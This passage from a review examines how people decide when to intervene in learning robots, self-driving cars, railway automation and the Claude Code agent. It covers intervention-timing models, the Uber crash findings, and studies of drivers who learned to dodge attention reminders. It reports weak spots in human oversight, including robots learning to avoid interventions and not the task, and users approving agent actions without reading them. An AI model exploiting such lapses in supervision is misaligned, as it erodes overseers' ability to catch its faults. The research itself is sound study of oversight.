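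A developer who can check how each attempt ended could remove the nine failures, but this wouldn't help with bad movements in attempts that eventually succeed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the operator watched constantly and every attempt succeeded, so a less attentive operator would mainly have stepped in later. If the operator took four seconds to react instead of two, about 15 bad actions before each intervention would stay in the data as examples for the robot to copy.

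Pronovost and colleagues simulated late and missed interventions. A robot that learned only to avoid interventions succeeded 62% of the time when the supervisor stepped in on time, but only 1% of the time when the supervisor was 32 time steps late. In another test, its success rate fell from 66% to 20% when the supervisor missed 99% of the moments when it should have stepped in. The researchers' own method, which also keeps the robot close to its original policy, succeeded at least 95% of the time in all of these tests.

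That result may be too optimistic about inattentive people. The simulated supervisor missed each step independently, so even at a 99% miss rate it would catch a fault lasting 100 steps about 63% of the time. A person who looks away for a whole attempt would miss the fault entirely.

Needless interventions hurt the researchers' method more. Its success rate fell to 61% when the supervisor needlessly stopped almost every attempt. Unlike a needless correction, an emergency stop doesn't show the robot an acceptable way to do the task, and it cuts the attempt short.

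Even when an attentive person doesn't step in, the robot learns little about how to do the task. In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander only if it descended too fast near the ground. The lander trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground.

### Predicting when a correction will come

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald analysed 7,435 attempts by the shape-placing arm, using data from 120 people. People corrected 3,585 of these attempts, often near the end of the arm's path. Late corrections are less useful for training because little of the arm's movement is left to change.

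People may also step in too late to fix the problem. *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in which 13 people watched a robot do household chores. Many didn't interrupt until the damage was done, for example after the robot had swept all the pretend broken glass onto the floor. Saving effort can't easily explain the delay, since waiting didn't make the mistake easier to fix. Some participants didn't seem to mind the robot colliding with things, so they may not have realised that they should stop it. The researchers plan to add a button that lets people warn of a likely mistake without stopping the robot.

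To find out what prompts corrections, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald described the arm's motion at each moment with seven features. They then used a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, to estimate from these features the probability that the person had stepped in by that moment. They compared it with the same network using only optimality, a measure of how efficiently the arm is moving towards the correct hole. In many earlier models, people become more likely to step in as the robot's behaviour becomes less optimal.

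The version with seven features was better at predicting whether people would correct an attempt, especially when the data included late corrections. It also predicted the time of the correction more accurately, except when the data covered only the earliest corrections.

The researchers then removed one feature at a time. They repeated this with corrections from the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the arm's path, and with all corrections. The table shows the main effects on a score that combines how many corrections the model caught with how many of its predictions were right.

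| Feature removed | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|
| Optimality | Worse for the 80%, 90% and full sets |
| Whether the arm is heading straight for the correct hole | Worse for the 80% and 90% sets |
| Whether its direction matches a smooth, natural path to that hole | Worse for the 80% set |
| Whether it keeps moving in the same direction | Worse for the full set only |
| Distance from the correct hole | Better for the 70%, 80% and 90% sets |

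The other two features were legibility and the arm's distance from where a natural path would have taken it. No single feature was essential, probably because several carry similar information. People seem to respond more to where the arm is heading than to how far it still has to go.

The researchers conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the motion. This comparison doesn't test that, because both versions of the network received a sequence of moments. The input also included the rest of the arm's planned path after each correction, so the predictions may partly rely on movement that nobody saw. The researchers divided the data by attempt, so the same person's corrections could appear in both the training and test data, and the model might do worse with a new supervisor.

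The timing of a correction can also help a robot infer what the person wants. Suppose someone takes hold of the arm at a moment when, according to the model, the chance of a correction is 30% if the red hole is right and 5% if the green hole is right. If both holes were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of red. Combining timing with the position and direction of the person's first push gave better estimates of the goal than either source alone, as long as the data left out corrections from the last 10% of the path. Timing added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go very close to the right hole.

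### Comparing one's own action with the robot's

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put the supervisor's mental model into the learning rule. They assume that people must decide whether to take over before they see the robot's next action. A person therefore compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. For a given action of their own, the probability that they step in is

Φ(value of their own action − expected value of the robot's action − *c*)

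Here *c* is the cost of stepping in, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, and larger numbers give higher probabilities.

Suppose a person's own action is worth 3, a good action by the robot is also worth 3, a bad one is worth −1, and *c* is 1. Someone who expects a good action half the time values the robot's next action at 1 and steps in with probability Φ(1), or 84%. Someone who expects a good action 90% of the time values that action at 2.6 and steps in with probability Φ(−0.6), or 27%, even if the robot is about to do the same thing in both cases.

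Under this rule, doing nothing is weaker evidence of approval. It suggests only that the person didn't expect their own action to be enough better than the robot's to justify the effort of taking over.

Korkmaz and Bıyık train one neural network to estimate what the person would do and another to estimate what the person expects. The first network also becomes the robot's new policy. The second represents the person's mental model and is no longer needed after training.

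In the user study, ten people supervised a robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole in a box. They watched three attempts by the initial policy, then used a game controller to take over whenever they wanted. In one part of the study, the robot updated its policy once, after five attempts, and in the other it updated it after every two attempts, for five rounds.

People intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, so always predicting no intervention would be right about 60% to 70% of the time. The model predicted interventions better than that, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

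In a separate test on the same task, the robot trained with MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each, while robots trained with the competing methods improved little. MILE also did well in simulation, but the simulated people followed MILE's own intervention rule, which probably gave it an advantage.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model assumes people accurately understand the robot's policy. Participants saw the robot make three attempts beforehand, which made an accurate understanding more likely. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method works when people trust a robot too much. The model also considers only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

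### Stepping in when progress stalls

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that people seem to wait before stepping in. Eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 2,000 attempts. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and used it to estimate how close the robot was to success at any moment.

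The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people were taking over, but they tended to step in after its progress had stopped or reversed. This held for every participant and every task. The novices in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment relied on similar signs. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes people taking over when a robot has trouble entering a difficult part of a task, then handing back control once it is through.

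Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this finding into a simple rule. The simulated person intervenes with one probability if the robot's progress over a recent period falls below a threshold, and with another probability otherwise. The next table compares this rule with two others on data that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

| Rule for predicting interventions | Share of predicted interventions that happened | Share of actual interventions predicted |
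|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress rule is the best of the three but still a rough guide. These figures imply that it predicts an intervention at about 29% of moments, while people intervened at about 8%. A stall roughly doubles the chance of an intervention, but even then people usually let the robot carry on. Differences in trust, attention or patience could explain some of those decisions. The comparison didn't include MILE's full rule, so it doesn't show whether adding a mental model would improve the predictions.

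People's corrections were often poor. When evaluated with the reference policy, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control. On average, people's actions while intervening would take about 3.2 times as many steps to reach success as the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for their ordinary demonstrations.

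The study measured the quality of people's actions, not whether the robot would have failed without them, so 30% to 48% is not the share of corrections that were unnecessary. A person may be right to take over from a stuck robot but then move it clumsily. They may also have a different but workable plan, such as gripping an object from the left when the reference policy grips it from the right.

A robot shouldn't copy every correction. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, the robot gets a bonus for trying the kind of action a person took, but it can still learn to prefer a better one. A separate estimate of success, which ignores the bonus, keeps the bonus from also rewarding what the robot did before the takeover. Otherwise, the robot could learn to get stuck because the correction that follows earns it a bonus.

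### Whether tolerance can change as the robot improves

None of these methods represents how a person's tolerance changes with the robot's record. The simulated supervisor in *RLIF* steps in when the robot's action is worse than an expert's by a fixed amount. Teegavarapu and colleagues use one threshold for every person and task throughout training. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald's model includes the current motion but not the outcome of earlier attempts. The shape-placing experiment included a better and a worse arm, so adding the arm's record to the model would be a natural next step.

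Liu and colleagues weight each action according to whether it came from a demonstration, an intervention, the moments before an intervention or the rest of the robot's own behaviour, and how common each category is. They call these weights "approximated human trust", but the weights don't estimate how much anyone trusts the robot. They also aren't based on the robot's past reliability, although *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes them that way.

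MILE comes closest because it updates its estimate of the person's mental model after each round, so the estimate could reflect that people now expect more of the robot. But the penalty for stepping in stays fixed, and nothing in the model links people's expectations to the successes and failures they have seen. The models that treat trust as a hidden state include that link, and a learning robot could use one to adjust the threshold for each person.

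If people become more tolerant as a robot improves, its remaining faults will increasingly count as approved behaviour, and it may stop improving. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the share of time people were in control fell over successive rounds in all four tasks. The robot also succeeded more often when the researchers tested it without help, so tolerance alone doesn't explain the fall. But each task had a single operator, and we can't tell from the data how much of the fall came from that person leaving more to the robot. Liu and colleagues expect people to adjust how they intervene as the robot's policy changes.

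If people instead become less tolerant, they will start correcting smaller faults. A robot that receives the same penalty for every intervention could then be penalised as often as before, despite having improved. This might be useful, since the robot would keep refining its behaviour, but anyone judging its progress by the number of interventions would underestimate it.

When Liu and colleagues limited how much data the robot could keep, discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions worked best. This should also remove many failures that nobody noticed. However, if people intervene less as their trust grows, the robot would keep mostly older attempts.

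The timing of a robot's updates may also affect people's expectations. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people may assume that a robot won't repeat a mistake they have corrected. But a robot that updates only after a batch of attempts will keep repeating the mistake until then. A supervisor could then give up on teaching it, as some may have done with the worse shape-placing arm.

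Letting the robot decide when to ask for help doesn't necessarily avoid these problems. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a robot whose criterion for asking changes as its policy improves. The robot learns this criterion by imitating people's decisions to intervene, so if those people had become too tolerant of the robot, it would learn to ask too rarely.

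Researchers could measure changes in tolerance directly by replaying the same faulty motion early and late in training. If people stepped in at a different point the second time, the difference couldn't be due to the motion. A control group would need to see the motion twice without the robot improving in between, to separate the effect of the robot's record from the effects of practice and fatigue.

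## Evidence from vehicles and other systems in use

Most laboratory robots fail often, because researchers need failures to study. Cars and railway control systems in everyday use fail far less, and people supervise them for months or years. Records from these systems show what people do when a mistake could kill someone. But researchers don't set the failure rate or randomly assign drivers to better and worse cars, so they have much more difficulty telling whether a system's past reliability changed how people supervised it.

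### Test drivers in California

California requires companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, when control passes from the car to the human driver. In an automatic disengagement, the car detects a problem and alerts the driver to take over. In a manual one, the driver decides to take over without an alert, so only manual disengagements show when people choose to intervene.

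Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015, when the cars drove about 460,000 miles autonomously, 92% of them in Google's cars. At both Google and Mercedes-Benz, the only companies to report exact times, drivers took control about 0.83 seconds after an alert on average. Reaction times were slightly longer after a company's cars had driven more miles, with a correlation of 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz. Dixit and colleagues suggest that drivers reacted more slowly because they had come to trust the cars.

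Both correlations are statistically significant but very small. Miles driven account for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times, and an increase of one standard deviation in miles goes with reactions only about a tenth of a second slower. Something other than trust could easily cause a delay that short. For example, a better car might hand over control in less urgent situations. The miles are also the company's total, so they don't show how much experience each driver had. And the drivers were reacting to an alert, so these times provide little evidence about when people would step in without one.

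Dixit and colleagues also found that manual disengagements were more common in months with more automatic ones, with a correlation of 0.73. They argue that drivers who have seen a car give up control trust it less and take over more often. But bad weather or a difficult route would increase both kinds of disengagement. The analysis also seems to combine two companies with very different disengagement rates, about one per 1,000 miles for Google and almost one per mile for Mercedes-Benz. That gap could produce a high correlation even if no driver responded to the car's record.

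Google's reports included an unusual check on whether interventions were necessary. For 69 manual disengagements, the company used a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Thirteen would have ended in a collision. Google considered the other 56 important for safety too, for example because the car had not yielded properly to a pedestrian. However, test drivers could also take over for comfort, and Google reported only the manual disengagements that safety required, so the reports can't show what share of all interventions were unnecessary.

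### Why takeovers become rarer

By 2019, Google's project had become Waymo, and its cars drove much further between disengagements. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Waymo reported 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles that year, or one per 13,182 miles. The cars had probably improved a lot, but as with the learning robots described earlier, the count would also fall if people became more willing to let mistakes pass.

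The table uses invented numbers to show three ways that reported takeovers could halve over the same distance.

| | Coming failures | Failures the driver corrected | Failures left uncorrected | Unnecessary takeovers | Takeovers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 75 | 60 | 15 | 20 | 80 |
| Second year, if the car improves | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Second year, if drivers become more tolerant | 75 | 35 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
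| Second year, if the company reports fewer takeovers | 75 | 60 | 15 | 20 | 40 |

Easier roads would have the same effect as a better car. Drivers could seem more tolerant because they had come to trust the car, or because the more cautious drivers had left.

Separating automatic disengagements from those initiated by drivers would help, since changes in automatic ones don't depend on drivers' willingness to step in. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* describes an analysis of 159,840 disengagements in California that stressed this distinction.

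### A failure that nobody corrected

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash using the car's data and video of the operator, an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
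|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Had not yet detected the woman | Began looking down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detected her but classified her as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Repeatedly changed its classification and did not predict that she would cross its path | Was looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculated that a collision was imminent but held back from braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
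| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Disengaged when the operator steered | Took hold of the steering wheel |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid unnecessary emergency manoeuvres after false alarms. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

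The operator had looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without consequence. Four minutes after that, the car alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could therefore respond to an alert even though she was not watching closely enough to notice a failure without one.

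The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, citing laboratory research in which people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed. That fits the attention account, but a single crash can't show that the car's record made her stop watching the road. Nobody had measured her trust in the car, and she had put her phone in the console before the drive began. She might have watched the show because she was bored, even if she knew the car could fail.

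Uber's management also made such a failure more likely. The NTSB's summary lists the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Over 11 months, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported this operator, and Uber had given her a performance award.

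Company rules also affect when operators step in. In an emergency, Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not because the car had misclassified something. California's test drivers were told to take over as often as they felt necessary. An Uber operator who waited longer might have been following instructions rather than trusting the car more.

When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in each car. It also installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds.

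### How attention changes over weeks of use

Ordinary drivers use less capable systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 first-time users of such a system for a month as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot.

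Autopilot reminded drivers to pay attention if it did not detect them nudging the steering wheel. If they did not respond, the reminders became more insistent, and the car eventually slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), an account by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of its study, reports that drivers received 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles on Autopilot.

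From the first week to the fourth, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, but the number that escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to stop a reminder quickly. Around the time of the reminders, they increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel, so the fall in escalated reminders did not mean that they were becoming more attentive.

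The reminders are an imperfect measure of attention, because drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of them. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues also list 12 versions of the car's software in use during the study, so changes in the system could have affected how people behaved.

A second study in the IIHS account followed 29 people who used a similar system in a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than without it. The researchers split them into three groups by their cars' software. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time. This group had newer software and included only people who drove a lot on highways, so the study can't show why it differed.

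People can monitor a system less closely without using it more often. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, drivers used a system for six to eight weeks without significantly changing how often they turned it on or how quickly they turned it back on after a disengagement. Those measures alone would not show whether drivers had changed how closely they watched the road.

### Tesla drivers who seemed ready to take over

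Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 that involved a "tricky situation". Several people reviewed each of these until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and in every case they judged that the driver had.

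*MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, gives slightly different totals but more detail about how drivers responded. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the tricky situations and reacted to it in time in another 4.5%.

However, the researchers looked only at moments when Autopilot disengaged. The sample therefore left out any Autopilot mistake that the driver missed and that did no harm. This means the study can't show what share of Autopilot's failures drivers missed, and its perfect result is much less surprising than it seems.

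The absence of crashes in the data is also weak evidence of safety. According to Rei's summary, the drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them (about 112,500 miles) on Autopilot. Dixit and colleagues cite a rate of about one crash per 2.07 million miles on California's roads. At ten times that rate, the drivers would still have had a 58% chance of covering their Autopilot miles without a crash.

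The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* adds that the drivers were not typical. Some were Tesla owners who volunteered, often through online fan forums. Others borrowed cars from MIT after the researchers checked their records and gave them more training than most buyers receive. People who know researchers are recording them may also drive more carefully.

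Fridman and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with those of Mueller and colleagues, whose data came from the same MIT research programme. A driver might look at a phone on an empty motorway, then watch closely or switch Autopilot off before a difficult junction. The first behaviour would appear in a study of attention reminders and the second in a study of disengagements. Dividing attention this way would be sensible if drivers could predict where the car would fail, but it would not protect them from an unexpected failure on an easy road.

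The Drive reports that Fridman and colleagues also suggested that drivers stayed vigilant because Autopilot was imperfect and they had learned its limits by experimenting with it. If so, drivers might become less vigilant as the system improves and they see fewer failures.

Interviews with 103 drivers who had used two Tesla systems, reported in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, give this idea some support. Some drivers said they felt less stress and put in less effort with Autopilot, and that they took their eyes off the road. With FSD Beta, a test version of a more ambitious system, drivers described more stress and effort but said they were better able to take over. But FSD Beta also drove on city streets, where people have more to watch for, so the difference may not have come from its reliability. The findings also depend on what drivers remembered and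 were willing to admit.

### What prompts a driver to take over

A study of takeovers on ordinary roads suggests that people respond strongly to what the car is doing at that moment. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected video and vehicle data for 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They analysed the 6,206 in which the driver continued in the same lane or behind the same car, and excluded the other 62%, in which the driver took over for a planned manoeuvre such as a turn or the reason was unclear. A raw count of takeovers may therefore depend more on the route than on trust.

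The design of the car also affects how many takeovers are counted. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when a driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while Tesla's and General Motors' systems stop steering. The same small correction could therefore count as a takeover in a Tesla but not in a Ford.

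Wang and Zhou also found that the recorded time of a takeover is often later than the driver's decision. In 65.6% of takeovers by braking or steering, drivers began to brake or steer before the system disengaged. Using the moment of disengagement as the moment of intervention would make these drivers look slower than they were.

To study what prompted the takeovers, the researchers used looming, which is the speed at which a car is closing on the one ahead divided by the gap between them. If the gap is 30 metres and shrinking by 3 metres per second, looming is 0.1 per second, and the cars would collide in ten seconds. With a gap of 15 metres and the same closing speed, looming is 0.2 per second, and they would collide in five.

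Researchers fitted a model of how people brake to 822 cases in which drivers had just taken over and were still following the same car. They then applied it to the period before takeovers, simulating one second of human driving from the same starting position. Drivers were more likely to take over when the real car produced more looming (the apparent growth of the car ahead as the gap closes) than the simulated driver would have.

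This is similar to the idea in MILE, the learning method described earlier, that people compare the robot's action with their own. But Wang and Zhou's model of human driving is based on people who had just decided to take over, and who may have braked harder than usual. The model therefore may not represent how they would have driven if they had been in control all along.

The study did not measure trust or test whether drivers tolerated more looming from a car with a better record. Researchers could compare drivers' thresholds across the 99 models, but cautious people may choose different cars from confident ones. A stronger test would be to compare how the same drivers respond to similar approaches before and after a software update.

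### Railway signallers who understood the system

Balfe and colleagues observed 21 British railway signallers, each with at least five years' experience of a system that sets train routes automatically. The system doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict when it will make a poor choice. They can switch it off, but they usually leave it on and override individual decisions.

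An observer recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, although signallers at the same workstation were handling nearly identical traffic.

The researchers compared the questionnaire answers of the eight signallers who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with those of the five who intervened most. Those who intervened less reported more trust in the system and were more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The groups differed significantly on seven of the 19 statements, when about one difference would be expected by chance. However, many statements covered related topics, so the seven results are not independent.

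Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems. But all the signallers used the same kind of system, so differences in its actual reliability could not explain much of the variation between them. Their beliefs about its reliability seemed to matter, since those who intervened less were more likely to say they could rely on it to work as intended. A study that included both reliable and unreliable systems might well find a larger effect of reliability.

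The relationship could also run the other way, as in Lee and See's feedback loop, because a signaller who often sets routes before the system can act has fewer chances to learn how it works.

Signallers' trust was not related to how much they monitored the system. That doesn't fit the attention account, in which people watch a system less as they come to trust it. But the groups were small, and monitoring was part of the signallers' professional routine. None left the workstation for more than three minutes.

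The results also show why people may keep using a system they think is worse than they are. Most signallers considered the automation less competent than themselves, but someone chose not to use it in only one of the 24 observations. Lee and Moray's theory would predict more manual control, but it may not apply as well when people can correct a single decision and leave the rest of the work to the machine.

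Even a 90-minute observation may be a poor guide to a person's usual behaviour. The researchers happened to observe one signaller twice at the same workstation. He intervened much more on one occasion than the other, although the trains were running smoothly both times.

### Software agents

People also supervise software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. But the share of turns in which people interrupted it also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

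Both can be true because a person who is asked to approve each step can stop a bad action by refusing it. Suppose that over 100 turns, a new user refuses six actions and interrupts five times, stopping the agent 11 times in total. Over the same number of turns, an experienced user who approves everything automatically has no requests to refuse, but watches for trouble and interrupts nine times. The experienced user therefore stops the agent less often despite interrupting more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes a similar shift from reviewing each action to intervening when needed.

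More automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean more trust. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may not have learned how to change the setting. Experienced users may also give it different tasks, and people who found it unreliable may have stopped using it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* mentions trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible reasons why the agent works longer without stopping.

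Even manual approval can involve little supervision. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers, and those who found monitoring more demanding were more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand.
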